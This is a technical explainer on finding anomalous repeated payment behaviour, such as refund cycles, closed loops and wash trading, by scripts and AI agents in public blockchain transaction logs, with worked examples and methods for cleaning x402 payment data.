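# Detecting anomalous repeated behaviour by autonomous agents from public transaction logs

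## What a public transaction log shows and what counts as a repeated pattern

A blockchain is a database of transactions that anyone can read, with identical copies kept on many computers. People and companies now let software spend money on blockchains, and in some of that software an AI model chooses the actions. Because the record is public, an outsider can search it for odd behaviour that recurs, such as a program that withdraws $50 and puts it back every half hour. Such a search can reveal a fault or a fraud, and can show how much of the traffic on a payment network is real. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136,708,672 payments, worth $44.1 million, that software made through a protocol called x402 on one blockchain in 280 days. In 21% of them, the money either stayed in one wallet or circulated within a closed group of wallets.

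### Reading the log

A public transaction log is a permanent record of every transaction on a blockchain that anyone can read. The five rows below are invented examples from a blockchain that adds a block of transactions every twelve seconds. Amounts are in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a token that its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem for one US dollar. A, B and C are wallets, and P is a contract.

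| Row | Block | Time | Signed and sent by | USDC moved | Amount | Network fee (ether) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 10:00:00 | A | P to A | 50.00 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 1020 | 10:04:00 | A | A to P | 50.00 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1025 | 10:05:00 | A | A to B | 20.00 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 1030 | 10:06:00 | B | B to C | 20.00 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1030 | 10:06:00 | C | C to A | 19.99 | 0.0001 |

Each letter stands for an address, an account identifier with no name attached. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain that runs programs, an address has 42 characters. Ethereum's guide *Ethereum accounts* distinguishes two kinds of account. One kind belongs to whoever holds its private key, a secret number that produces signatures. Creating such an account is free, so one person can have thousands. Analysts usually call the address of this kind of account a wallet, though strictly a wallet is the application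 through which someone uses the account. The other kind is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, which has no key and runs only when a transaction calls it. Every row therefore traces back to a transaction that someone or something signed with a key. In row 1, for example, A signed a transaction that called contract P, and P's code then released the money to A.

A transaction is a signed instruction from an account. The companion guide *Transactions* lists its fields, which include the sender, the receiving address, an amount of ether (Ethereum's own currency), a counter that numbers the sender's transactions, and input data that specifies which contract function to run. In a stablecoin payment, the receiving address may not be that of the account being paid. When A pays B in row 3, for example, the transaction goes to the USDC contract, and the input data contains B's address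 and the amount.

Event logs make this easier to follow. A contract writes short entries called events to the blockchain as it runs, and outside software can collect them to list, for instance, every transfer of a given token, as explained in *Events and logs* from Besu, a program for running an Ethereum node. The "USDC moved" and "Amount" columns come from events, while the sender and the fee come from the transaction.

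The network fee pays for computation, which is measured in units of gas. In the example in *Transactions*, a plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units, and the fee is 0.0042 ether at the example's gas price. If a contract rejects a call, the blockchain undoes the transfer, but the sender still pays the fee and the failed transaction stays in the block, according to *Blocks*. An analyst can therefore see failed transactions as well as successful ones.

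The time column alone does not always show the order of transactions. It gives the time of the block, which all its transactions share. Rows 4 and 5 have the same time, but transactions within a block are strictly ordered, so B certainly paid C before C paid A. Block time, the interval between blocks, differs between blockchains and can change. Ethereum's is twelve seconds. Base, a cheaper blockchain that the exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, went from one block every two seconds to five blocks a second on 5 November 2026. Its standard timestamp is still in whole seconds, so several consecutive blocks now share a timestamp, and only their block numbers give their order.

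### Cycles and loops

Rows 1 and 2 form an extract-and-refund cycle, in which a wallet takes value from a contract or another party and then returns the same or nearly the same value. After row 2, A and P each hold as much USDC as they did before row 1, and A has paid two network fees. The order is part of the definition, because reversing the rows would give a deposit followed by a withdrawal, which is what many contracts are for. The word "extract" does not imply theft. If P is a lending contract, rows 1 and 2 are a four-minute loan and its repayment.

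Rows 3 to 5 form a closed loop, a flow through two or more wallets in which the value ends where it began. Twenty dollars go from A to B to C and back to A, less one cent. A search for refunds would miss this loop because it compares what two parties have sent each other, and no two wallets in these rows have paid each other in both directions. A refund is also a closed loop only when the counterparty is a wallet, because the money then goes from one wallet to another and back.

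The meaning of a loop depends on who controls the wallets, which may not matter for a refund. If one person holds the keys to A, B and C, the twenty dollars never left that person's control. If three strangers hold them, A may have bought something from B, B something from C, and C something from A, and the loop has no significance. The log doesn't record whether the same person controls several wallets. Sometimes the overall pattern of payments still leaves little doubt about their effect. Ling and colleagues found four groups in which one address funded a set of wallets, the wallets paid a single collecting address, and the collecting address sent everything back into the group. These collecting addresses moved $779,488.96, none of which reached anyone outside the groups. An even simpler pattern is a wallet that pays itself, which appears as one row with the same address as sender and recipient.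 Ling and colleagues also counted 27.5 million of these payments, 98% of them made by three wallets.

### Who or what holds the key

Any program that can read an account's key can sign with it, so the guide *Transactions* is out of date in describing the sender's account as one "managed by a human". The controller of a wallet may be a person who decides on each payment, a script that follows fixed rules written in advance, or an agent, which is software in which an AI model chooses the actions. Given the same inputs, a script does the same thing every time, unless its author built in some randomness. A language model's output can vary between runs on identical inputs, as Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, although the blockchain then executes the resulting transaction in a fixed way.

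Mixed arrangements are common, so it is often hard to classify a transaction as the work of a person, a script or an agent. In Algithami's survey, some systems only read the blockchain, some draft transactions for someone else to sign, some act within delegated limits, and some sign on their own. A person who approves an agent's draft leaves the same row in the log as a person who typed out the transaction. An agent can also write a script and leave it running, so that the script makes payments by a rule the agent chose.

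Several fields in the log give indirect evidence of whether a person, a script or an agent controls a wallet. Activity at every hour of the day makes a lone person less likely. The amounts, the functions called and the order of the calls may suggest a fixed routine, and the address that first funded the wallet may connect it to a known service. None of this evidence is conclusive. Payments exactly every ten minutes could come from a script or from an agent started by a timer. Irregular payments could come from a person, an agent, or a script with a random delay.

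Some wallets are labelled as agents in public registries provided by ERC-8004, a standard that went live in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service address. Registrations are self-declared, so they do not show that an AI model runs the wallet.

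A public transaction log does not contain the prompt that an agent received, the model's reasoning, the operator's instructions or the name of the model. A sender can put any text in a transaction's input data, but that text is only the sender's unverified claim. To establish these facts, an analyst usually needs the operator's own records.

### One x402 payment, step by step

Most of the large-scale evidence on software that makes payments comes from x402, a protocol in which a program pays for a web request with a stablecoin transfer. The x402 project launched it in May 2025, reviving the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required". Circle notes that the buyer can be an AI agent, an application that a person operates or any other program that makes web requests. The use of x402 therefore does not identify the controller either. The x402 specification gives the example of a purchase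 of market data. That purchase runs as follows, with the work divided as x402's *Facilitator* describes.

1. The buyer's program asks a server for the data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price: 10,000 of the smallest units of USDC, which is one cent. The reply also names the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit of 60 seconds.
3. The program signs an authorisation and sends its request again with the authorisation attached. The format comes from Kim, Britz and Knott (2020), in *ERC-3009*. It has six fields: payer, payee, amount, the earliest and latest times at which the authorisation is valid, and a random number that prevents anyone from using it twice. No money has moved yet.
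4. The server checks the authorisation, often through a facilitator, a service that verifies and submits payments for sellers without holding their funds. The checks cover the signature, the payer's balance, the amount and the time window.
5. The server does the work and asks the facilitator to settle.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the USDC contract from an address of its own, called a relayer, which pays the network fee. The contract checks the signature, writes an event called AuthorizationUsed and moves the cent.
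7. Once the blockchain confirms the transfer, the server sends the data.

Only step 6 is recorded in the log, as a settlement, which is one completed x402 payment. In the invented table, it would be a sixth row showing a relayer under "Signed and sent by", a transfer of 0.01 USDC from the buyer to the seller, and a fee paid by the relayer. Treating the sender as the payer would lead to a serious misreading of the traffic, because in the data of Ling and colleagues, 129 relayers submitted the payments of 491,587 payers. The web address of the data, its description, the server's answer and the 402 code stay in the exchange between the two machines, so nothing in the row itself marks the payment as x402.

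This sequence has no refund step, so a seller who returns the cent makes a separate transfer. An analyst looking for cycles has to match that transfer to the original by address, amount and time. The log records the time of settlement, which comes after the server has done its work. Kim and colleagues warn that people who rely on relayers may not control exactly when a transaction goes in.

Some x402 payments never appear as separate entries in the log. One of Circle's services collects signed authorisations and settles only the net amounts, in batches. A payment and its refund in the same batch could cancel out and leave nothing in the log.

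### Three questions to keep apart

Suppose rows 1 and 2 recur every half hour for a week, giving 336 cycles and 672 rows. The analyst has to ask whether there is a repetition, whether it is more than chance, and what explains it. Each question needs its own evidence, and it is easy to mistake a confident answer to one for an answer to the next.

To establish repetition, an analyst counts cases under a stated rule. The rule must specify how close the returned amount must be to the amount taken, how long the money may stay out, and whether the counterparty must be the same each time. The amount returned in row 5 was one cent short of 20 dollars, which most rules would allow. But if the rule allows a shortfall of ten per cent and a gap of a month, many busy wallets will appear to extract and refund, so it is safer to set the rule before looking at the count.

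Even a high count may result from the way a wallet normally does business. If P deals only in lots of 50 USDC, every withdrawal matches every later deposit, even when the two are unrelated. Prices have the same effect. Ling and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays a metered service a tenth of a cent per call and so legitimately produces a long run of identical amounts. To say that 336 cycles are too many, an analyst needs a null model, which is an explicit description of what the data would look like without the suspected pattern.

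Suppose the 336 cycles pass that test too. The half-hour rhythm makes coincidence a poor explanation, but it doesn't show what causes the cycles. A developer's script may be checking that withdrawals from P still work. A faulty program may fail to register each withdrawal as complete, reverse it and try again. P's owner may also control A and want P to look busy, which would be wash trading (transactions among wallets under common control, made to look like real activity). Or an AI model with a vague instruction to keep funds available may be repeating a pointless routine. All of these could produce the same 672 rows, and a more extreme result in the test against chance would do little to distinguish between them. Finding out who first funded A, or who owns P, might help more.

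## Turning raw logs into a reliable table of payments

Before an analyst can say who first funded a wallet, or how often it repeats a cycle, the log has to become a table with one row per payment. The log itself consists of calls to contracts and of the events that contracts write, and one payment produces several of each. Suppose that A buys data from B for one cent over x402, and that relayer R submits the payment. The raw records of that transaction are:

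| Record | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | R calls the USDC contract to move 0.01 from A to B | Gives the relayer, R |
| Call 2 | The USDC contract forwards the call to a second contract, which holds its code | None: delete |
| Event 1 | AuthorizationUsed: A, and the authorisation's random number | Gives the payer, A |
| Event 2 | Transfer: A to B, 0.01 | Gives the recipient and the amount |

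To build the table, the analyst chooses which events count as payments, identifies the payer of each one, removes failed and duplicate records, marks what the data do not cover, and finally links addresses that seem to belong together. Mistakes in the early steps can later look like real behaviour. For example, if Call 2 stays in the data, A appears to make every payment twice.

### Choosing the events

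Nothing in the log marks a payment as x402, so the analyst has to identify these payments from other information in the log, most obviously the relayer's address and the AuthorizationUsed event. Ling and colleagues tried each of these, and then both together, on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The highest of the three totals was almost a thousand times the lowest.

Selecting by relayer gave about $42.3 billion, the value of every USDC transfer sent by any of the 5,587 addresses that relayed at least one authorised payment in the period. This rule is far too loose because the owners of these addresses also use them for treasury transfers and trading. Selecting by event gave a closer figure of $772 million, from 140,274,969 payments, but the USDC contract writes the same event for any transfer with an ERC-3009 authorisation, whether or not a web request prompted it. Requiring both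 the event and one of 129 known x402 relayers gave $44.1 million, from 136,708,672 settlements.

Adding the list of relayers to the event rule removed 94% of the value but only 2.5% of the payments, because relatively few large transfers carried most of the money. In the wider set, 57,356 transfers of more than $1,000 made up 89% of the value. An analyst counting repetitions would therefore get a similar overall count from either rule, but dollar totals mean very little unless the analyst states which rule was used.

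The same problem is larger on other blockchains. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted authorised USDC payments on five blockchains in August 2026 (*The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month*, 2026). One contract that moves USDC between blockchains received 88% of the value. Without it, the total falls from $2.59 billion to $317 million. Published totals for the same period also differ. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three 30-day figures: $24 million from the x402 website, about $3 million from the data company Allium, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that paid themselves or cycled funds.

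The combined rule is only as good as its list of relayers, and no official list exists. Ling and colleagues merged one from Allium with one from x402scan, a public website that tracks x402 payments. Allium's list has 30 facilitators. x402scan's has 29 of the same 30, and the missing one handled less than 0.01% of settlements. This agreement is reassuring, but both lists could miss the same facilitator. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* that such lists can miss facilitators that never registered or that have changed addresses. Labels also go out of date. Bitquery found that the one address publicly labelled as Coinbase's x402 facilitator had settled nothing on Base in the weeks it examined. The busiest unlisted relayers are therefore worth checking, since some may also be facilitators.

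### Recovering the payer

Because a relayer sends the transaction, the payer's address has to come from the events. Ling and colleagues read it from AuthorizationUsed and check it against the sender named in the Transfer event. In Xiong and colleagues' formal version, a transaction qualifies if the USDC contract writes both AuthorizationUsed(*a*, *n*) and Transfer(*a*, *r*, *v*) with the same payer *a* in both events. Here *n* is the authorisation's random number, *r* the recipient and *v* the amount.

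This works when a transaction contains one payment. When it contains several, the analyst also has to use the order of the events, pairing each AuthorizationUsed with the Transfer that follows it. Otherwise the analyst could match a payer who appears twice in a transaction with the wrong recipient or amount.

An analyst can also start from the calls. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, collected Base transactions that came from 105 published facilitator addresses or passed through the facilitators' contracts. They decoded the payer, recipient and amount from each call, then required a Transfer event with the same three values. Requiring the event is useful because a call contains only what the relayer requested, while the event records what the token contract did. Bitquery also reads the calls because, it says, its transfer records misreport this type of payment. An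 analyst should therefore compare calls and transfer records on a sample before relying on either.

Jin and colleagues counted only payments through listed facilitators, and found 11.64 million settlements worth $639,049 in 30 days of mid-2026. Bitquery did not apply that restriction, and found 9.7 million payments worth $35.9 million on Base in August. The periods differ, but the counts are similar, while Bitquery's total value is 56 times as high. Ling and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared counts with and without a list.

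The recipient may be an intermediary as well. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, a system through which clients hire agents, the client's payment goes to a shared escrow contract, which later pays the agent in an ordinary transfer with no AuthorizationUsed event. Xiong and colleagues examined 669 reviews of agents on Base that cited an x402 payment as evidence, and in 668 of them the payment had gone to this contract. A table that records only the first transfer would make the contract look like a very popular seller and omit the agents who did the work.

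If a job fails or expires, the same contract returns the client's money and writes an event called PaymentRefunded. Anyone looking for refunds should collect these events too. But the original deposit has no job number, so it may be impossible to match a refund to its deposit.

### Removing failed and duplicate records

Failed transactions do not belong in a table of payments. An analyst who builds the table from calls has to filter them out, but one who builds it from events does not, because the blockchain discards the events of failed transactions. Wang and colleagues counted 1,857,949 failed x402 transactions on Base between 1 October and 26 December 2025, or 1.99% of all attempts. In 56.2% of these failures, someone had already used or cancelled the authorisation, and in another 38.5% the payer did not have enough money.

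Failed transactions are still worth keeping in a separate table, since repeated failure may be the anomaly the analyst is looking for. Only 57 addresses submitted all of the roughly one million transactions with a used or cancelled authorisation, and ten of them submitted 76%. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with software replaying old authorisations, but note that ordinary retries or batch processing could produce the same pattern.

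Duplicates come mainly from forwarded calls such as Call 2 in the table above. The USDC contract passes each call to a second contract, and a database of calls lists both the original and the forwarded call. According to Bitquery, a count that ignores this counts everything twice. This is especially harmful when searching for repetition, because it produces pairs of payments with identical parties, amounts and times.

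Deleting rows that look identical can delete real payments, because a program that pays a fixed price several times a second produces genuine payments with the same payer, recipient, amount and timestamp. Jin and colleagues instead identify each payment by its transaction hash, a unique code for the transaction, together with the position of the event in the log. The position is needed because one transaction can contain more than one payment. In a sample of receipts, Ling and colleagues found an average of 1.015 settlements per transaction. If that average holds for their whole dataset, keeping one row per transaction would delete about two million real payments.

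### Marking gaps in coverage

Missing records look like inactivity. When Bitquery took its measurements on 5 September 2026, its data for the Base blockchain went back only 58 days, and it had no data for February on Arbitrum, another blockchain. Its charts mark the missing periods as unknown. An analyst who read them as zero would conclude that payments on Base began in July 2026, although Ling and colleagues counted 64 million there in November 2025 alone.

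A gap in the data can also make a pattern appear to start or end at the wrong time. If a wallet was already repeating a cycle before the data begins, the cycle will seem to start on the first day of the data, and the earliest deposit on record may not be the one that first funded the wallet. The simplest protection is a second table that lists, for each blockchain, the first and last block collected, any missing blocks, and the tokens and payment types included.

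Dune's *agentic payments*, a ready-made public table, includes x402 payments in several tokens. On Base and Polygon, however, the settlement-method column is filled in only for USDC transfers under ERC-3009. It is blank for payments through Permit2, another standard for signed token transfers, so filtering on that column will drop those payments without an error message.

Some purchases have no row of their own. x402's *Payment Schemes* describes three ways to charge: a fixed price, the actual cost up to a maximum, and batch settlement. In batch settlement, the buyer deposits money in an escrow contract and signs a new running total with each request, and the seller claims the money later. One transfer can cover hundreds or thousands of requests, so a program could repeat the same purchase all day and leave only a deposit and a claim in the log. Circle's netting service has a similar effect.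 The analyst can mark such payments as batched, but can't recover the individual purchases from the log.

The same query may return different results even when the database is complete. Results from repeated Bitquery queries varied by about 0.01%, depending on which copy of the database was used. On August's 18.3 million payments, that is about 1,800 rows, enough to change the result for a small wallet. Saving a fixed copy of the data before the analysis avoids the problem.

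### Linking addresses into clusters

A pattern spread across many addresses may be visible only when the analyst groups them. Ling and colleagues link wallets that received money from the same funder, often in identical amounts. In one case, a funder sent 337 wallets either 50.00 or 40.00 USDC each, and the wallets then made 31.6 million payments to a single address belonging to a service called lnpay. Nearly all of the funder's payments must also go to one set of wallets and the address that collects from them.

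Their other rule links batches of addresses with the same unusual ending. Addresses are effectively random, but a program can keep generating keys until one gives an address with the desired ending. A match between two addresses proves little, because each character has only 16 possible values. Among the 491,587 payers in the data, about 7,200 pairs would share their last six characters by chance. Ten addresses with the same six-character ending would be practically impossible by chance.

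The funding rule fails badly if the funder is an exchange. Exchanges pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from a few addresses, so a naive rule would treat all those customers as one owner. Routers, which are contracts that pass on trades and payments for many users, cause the same problem. If A is grouped with B and B with C, then A is also grouped with C, so one false link between two large clusters merges every wallet in both.

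Grouping addresses by owner can wrongly merge addresses that belong to different people. In Bitcoin, the usual rule assigned addresses to one owner if they spent money together in a single transaction. *Airdrops and Privacy* (2018) describes how Bitcoin's largest cluster formed partly by mistake, because the exchange Mt. Gox let customers import their private keys and the rule then merged customers' addresses with the exchange's own. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) found that naive merging could combine separate clusters even with a high threshold for accepting each link.

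Ling and colleagues therefore keep payments from exchanges, routers, bridges between blockchains, and relayers in the data, but don't use them to join wallets into a cluster. Payments to exchanges can still help link wallets. Many exchanges give each customer a personal deposit address and forward whatever arrives there to a main account. *Tutela* (2022), a tool for studying privacy on Ethereum, links wallets that pay into the same deposit address. It finds these addresses by looking for ones that receive a payment and soon forward a similar amount to a known exchange account.

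Excluding every contract would go too far, because people who run many wallets often fund them through a contract. In their study of free token giveaways, *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed exchange wallets and contracts from the list of suspects but kept the payments that contracts had distributed. Xiong and colleagues left contracts out of their main funding graph, then separately traced the contract payments to whoever had triggered them. On Base this worked for 155 of 157 wallets, and 80 of these had the same person or program behind their funding. Removing exchanges also requires a list of their addresses, because an exchange often pays withdrawals from an ordinary account with a private key rather than from a contract.

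### Counterfeit tokens and false funders

Anyone can create a token called USDC, and its contract can write a Transfer event that names any address as the sender. Scammers use this for address poisoning, in which they plant a transfer involving a look-alike address in a victim's history, hoping the victim will later copy the wrong address. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 55,064 counterfeit tokens and 37.7 million poisoning transfers of those tokens between November 2022 and May 2025. In 99.7% of these transfers, the event named the victim as the sender, although someone else had triggered it.

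Such an event appears as a real payment in a search for funders. When Bitquery traced the money behind a group of relayers on Base, almost every apparent funder was a fake of this kind. The main safeguards are to select tokens by their full contract address, never by name or symbol, and to compare wallet addresses in full, because a look-alike usually matches the first and last few characters. Two addresses with matching ends may therefore belong to a scammer and the stranger the scammer is imitating, so the rule about address endings is safer when the funding also matches.

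Selecting the genuine token contract still leaves some false funders. Dau and colleagues also found 14.8 million poisoning transfers of genuine tokens, 82% of which were for zero tokens. Token contracts generally let anyone trigger a zero-amount transfer from someone else's address. A funding record should therefore have an amount above zero, and preferably one large enough to pay for what the wallet did next.

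### What clustering changed

Before clustering, it took 112 payer wallets on Base to make up half of all settlements. After Ling and colleagues clustered the wallets by operator, their term for whoever runs a group of wallets, it took only three operators: lnpay (23.08% of settlements), a service called t54 (21.74%), and the wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 (20.13%).

The third of these is less secure than the others. It consists almost entirely of three wallets that received their first money from two different exchanges, so no funding rule links them. They do behave alike, for example by all stopping within the same two seconds. The result holds even if the wallets are treated separately, because the busiest of the three must have made at least 6.6% of all settlements, and adding that to the shares of lnpay and t54 gives more than half.

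The relayers were also less independent than they looked. Ling and colleagues ranked the 129 addresses by their share of settlements, and those from 4th to 12th place each had between 3.24% and 3.26%, or about 4.4 million settlements. Nine competing businesses would be unlikely to have such equal shares, but a program that assigns payments to its own addresses in turn would produce this result. Ling and colleagues conclude that a single operator is spreading its traffic across these addresses. The largest facilitator, Coinbase, has 40 of the listed addresses and 63.54% of settlements.

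Bitquery found a similar arrangement by tracing the funding of relayer wallets. Twenty wallets relayed nine in ten payments on Base, and one address had funded all twenty in matching instalments. Bitquery could not establish who owned them. Because these wallets served 74,942 sellers, a shared relayer should never count as a link between the people who use it.

A cluster of payers can also contain many independent customers. Some companies hold the keys to their customers' agent wallets and top them all up from one account. Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's product page as an example. In the log, 300 customers of such a company look the same as 300 wallets with one owner, because both cases show one funder, many wallets and often equal amounts. Ling and colleagues therefore do not claim that each cluster has a single controller. When they sort settlements into fictitious, internal and unattributed,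 they rely mainly on where the money goes after the wallets have spent it.

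## Finding extract-and-refund cycles and closed loops

Money can return to its starting point directly or through other wallets. A simple matching rule can find direct returns in a list of transfers between two addresses. Finding longer routes requires a map of who paid whom, but many loops in that map do not correspond to money that actually returned to its starting point.

### Matching withdrawals with returns

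An analyst can count extract-and-refund cycles for a wallet that both withdraws money from a contract and pays into it. The analyst first chooses a time window and an amount tolerance, here ten minutes and 1%, and then works through the table of payments as follows.

1. List the withdrawals and the payments, each in the order of the log.
2. For the first withdrawal, find every later payment that comes within ten minutes, differs from it by at most 1%, and is still unused.
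3. Pair the withdrawal with the earliest of these payments and mark that payment as used. If there is none, mark the withdrawal as unmatched.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining withdrawal.

A payment of *p* at time *s* can match a withdrawal of *w* at time *t* if 0 ≤ *s* − *t* ≤ 10 minutes and |*p* − *w*| ≤ 0.01*w*. If both are in the same block, the payment must come after the withdrawal.

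An analysis should report the number of pairs, the share of withdrawals with a match, the delay in each pair, and the value kept (the amount withdrawn minus the amount returned). It should exclude withdrawals in the last ten minutes of the data, because their returns may come after the data ends.

Analysts who trace money between blockchains have a similar problem. A bridge takes a deposit on one blockchain and pays out on another, and often only the time and amount connect the two. *SoK* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, lists time windows from five minutes to 6.4 days and amount tolerances from 0.5% to 20%. The longest window comes from a bridge whose users collect their money whenever they like, and a window that long hardly narrows the search. The right window therefore depends on how the contract works, and no standard value exists.

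The expanding time window used by the tracing tool *CONNECTOR* (2024) is unsuitable for finding refunds. It starts at 30 minutes and grows by 10% when the tool finds no candidate. This makes sense for tracing transfers across a bridge, where a payout normally follows each deposit. But an analyst looking for refunds does not know whether a return exists, and widening the window until something fits will usually produce an apparent match.

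### A worked example

Suppose wallet W makes 40 withdrawals of 50 USDC from contract Q and 120 payments into it over 30 days. The table shows what W pays back after each withdrawal.

| Withdrawals | What W pays back after each one | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50.00 after 4 minutes | 24 |
| 4 | 50.00 after 8 minutes | 4 |
| 3 | 49.75 after 4 minutes | 3 |
| 4 | 50.00 after 25 minutes | 4 |
| 2 | 48.50 after 4 minutes | 2 |
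| 2 | 25.00 after 3 minutes and 25.00 after 6 minutes | 4 |
| 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| None | Other payments of 1 to 5 USDC | 79 |

The withdrawals are 16 to 20 hours apart, except for the one with no return, which comes one minute after one of the 24 in the first row. None of the 79 small payments falls within ten minutes after a withdrawal.

With a ten-minute window and a 1% tolerance, the first three rows match. The resulting 31 pairs cover 77.5% of the withdrawals and 26% of the payments, with a median delay of four minutes. In these pairs, W takes out 1,550 USDC and returns 1,549.25, keeping 0.75 USDC. The test against chance estimates how many of the 31 pairs could be coincidences.

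Changing one or two settings at a time gives these counts:

| Setting | Pairs | Share of withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 1% | 31 | 77.5% |
| 5 minutes, 1% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 60 minutes, 1% | 35 | 87.5% |
| 10 minutes, exact amount | 28 | 70% |
| 10 minutes, 5% | 33 | 82.5% |
| 60 minutes, 5% | 37 | 92.5% |
| 10 minutes, 1%, payments reusable | 32 | 80% |
| 1 day, 1% | 35 | 87.5% |

All of these settings support the statement that W soon returns most of what it takes, but a report of the exact number of cycles needs to include the settings used.

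The reusable-payment count is wrong because it matches the same payment to two withdrawals. The withdrawals came a minute apart, and only one payment of 50 followed. Some analysts apply a stricter rule than using each payment once, and accept a match only if there is exactly one candidate. If W's analyst requires this in both directions, so that the payment must also have only one possible withdrawal, neither withdrawal is matched and the count is 30.

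The one-day window produces many false pairs, although it gives the same count as the one-hour window. It pairs the first withdrawal that lacks a full return with the next withdrawal's payment, 16 to 20 hours later. It then has to pair the next withdrawal with the payment after that, and the error continues to the end of the data. The delays jump from minutes to most of a day, but an analyst who looked only at the count would miss this because the count stays at 35.

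Every withdrawal is for 50 USDC, so the amount can't show which return belongs to which withdrawal. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, faced the same problem with a service that accepts only fixed amounts to hide who is withdrawing whose deposit. They first linked deposits and withdrawals that shared an address or whose addresses had paid each other. They then paired each remaining deposit with the earliest withdrawal after it. This second step linked a further 15 to 22% of withdrawals, but they regard it as their weakest evidence.

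Matching involves much less guesswork when a contract writes the same order number into both events. In the survey by Zheng and colleagues, a study that relied mainly on such identifiers matched 99.8% of bridge transactions, while one that had only ordinary fields matched 67.55% of withdrawals of standard tokens on its bridge. An unmatched withdrawal therefore deserves a closer look when nearly everything else matches, but means very little when a third of withdrawals fail to match. Nine of W's withdrawals are unmatched, but W kept the full 50 USDC in only one case.

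### Partial refunds and the running balance

The two withdrawals that W repaid in halves have no match at any reasonable tolerance, because each payment is only 25 USDC. A running balance can find them. The analyst goes through the withdrawals and payments together, in order:

1. When W withdraws money, open an entry for the amount.
2. When W pays Q, subtract the payment from the oldest open entry, and carry any excess over to the next one.
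3. When no more than 1% of an entry remains, close it as returned.
4. When an entry is ten minutes old, close it as unreturned and record what remains.

When W repays a withdrawal in halves, the entry falls from 50 to 25 after three minutes and to zero after six. The method finds 33 returned withdrawals: the original 31 and these two. It also handles a single payment of 100 USDC that repays two withdrawals of 50.

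The balance also gives a closure ratio, the share of the value leaving a starting point that later returns to it, without needing an amount tolerance. W took 2,000 USDC in total and returned 1,746.25 USDC, or 87.3%, counting only returns made within ten minutes of a withdrawal. This includes the two returns of 48.50 USDC that the cycle count excludes.

A running balance can produce false matches for a wallet that pays often. If W bought a service from Q for 5 USDC every minute, ten ordinary purchases would appear to repay each withdrawal. The analyst should therefore record how many payments it took to close each entry, and distrust entries that needed many. Zheng and colleagues describe matching groups of transfers to each other as an open problem, and suggest reporting several possible combinations, each with a confidence level.

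### Loops through several wallets

To find longer loops, the analyst draws a graph in which each address is a point and each payment is an arrow from payer to recipient. A strongly connected component is the largest possible group of addresses in which one can get from any address to any other by following the arrows. If A pays B, B pays C and C pays A, the three are in one component. Every loop lies inside a component, so the analyst can ignore payments between components. Finding the components is a good first step because a computer can do it quickly even in a very large graph.

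But a component does not show that money returned to where it started. Suppose A paid B on Monday, C paid A on Tuesday and B paid C on Wednesday. The payments form a circle, but no dollar can have travelled all the way round it, wherever it started. The next step is to list the cycles and keep those whose payments are in time order. *Fast Parallel Algorithms for Enumeration of Simple, Temporal, and Hop-Constrained Cycles* (Blanuša, Atasu and Ienne, 2023) calls these temporal cycles. Each payment is later than the last, and no address appears twice except the one where the cycle starts and ends.

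Listing cycles can take a very long time, because a graph may contain far more cycles than addresses. The standard method, Johnson's algorithm, follows one path at a time and records dead ends to avoid exploring them again. Even so, analysts usually limit how long a cycle may last and how many payments it may contain. Blanuša and colleagues note that long cycles are less likely to be money laundering, because each extra step raises the risk of being caught. This is a weaker reason for a low limit on payments when software makes them and someone else pays the network fees, because extra steps then cost almost nothing.

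The number of cycles can also greatly overstate how many times money went round. If A paid B ten times, B paid C ten times and C paid A ten times, there are 1,000 ways to choose one payment from each set, and many of them may be in time order. But if each payment counts once, the money went round at most ten times. *Understanding Money Trails of Suspicious Activities in a cryptocurrency-based Blockchain* (2021) gives priority to earlier payments and uses each payment only once, which reduces six cycles to three in its small example. The same rule applies to refunds, where each return can match only one withdrawal.

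### Testing whether anyone's position changed

Loops that split and rejoin are hard to find by following single cycles. If A sends 100 USDC to B, who sends 60 to C and 40 to D, and both send the money on to A, no single cycle carries the full amount. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, avoid this problem by checking whether each participant ended with what it had at the start, regardless of the route the money took.

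One study of trades on two Ethereum exchanges, IDEX and EtherDelta, between 2017 and 2020 uses a two-step method. The first step finds groups of accounts that repeatedly trade in circles. For each token, it draws an arrow from each seller to each of their buyers, weighted by the number of trades. It then finds the strongly connected components, adds one to each component's score, subtracts one from every weight, and deletes the arrows that reach zero. It repeats this until no arrows are left. If A sold to B five times and B sold to A three times, the pair scores 3. Components that score at least 100 go on to the second step.

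The second step takes a group's trades in one token during one hour and calculates each account's net position, which is the amount bought minus the amount sold. The trades count as wash trades if every net position satisfies

|net position| ≤ 1% × mean trade size.

If the trades fail the test, the program removes the last one and tests the rest, and continues until only one trade is left. It then repeats the search with windows of a day and a week, leaving out trades it has already labelled. Removing trades one at a time takes at most *n* tests for *n* trades, while testing every subset would take about 2ⁿ.

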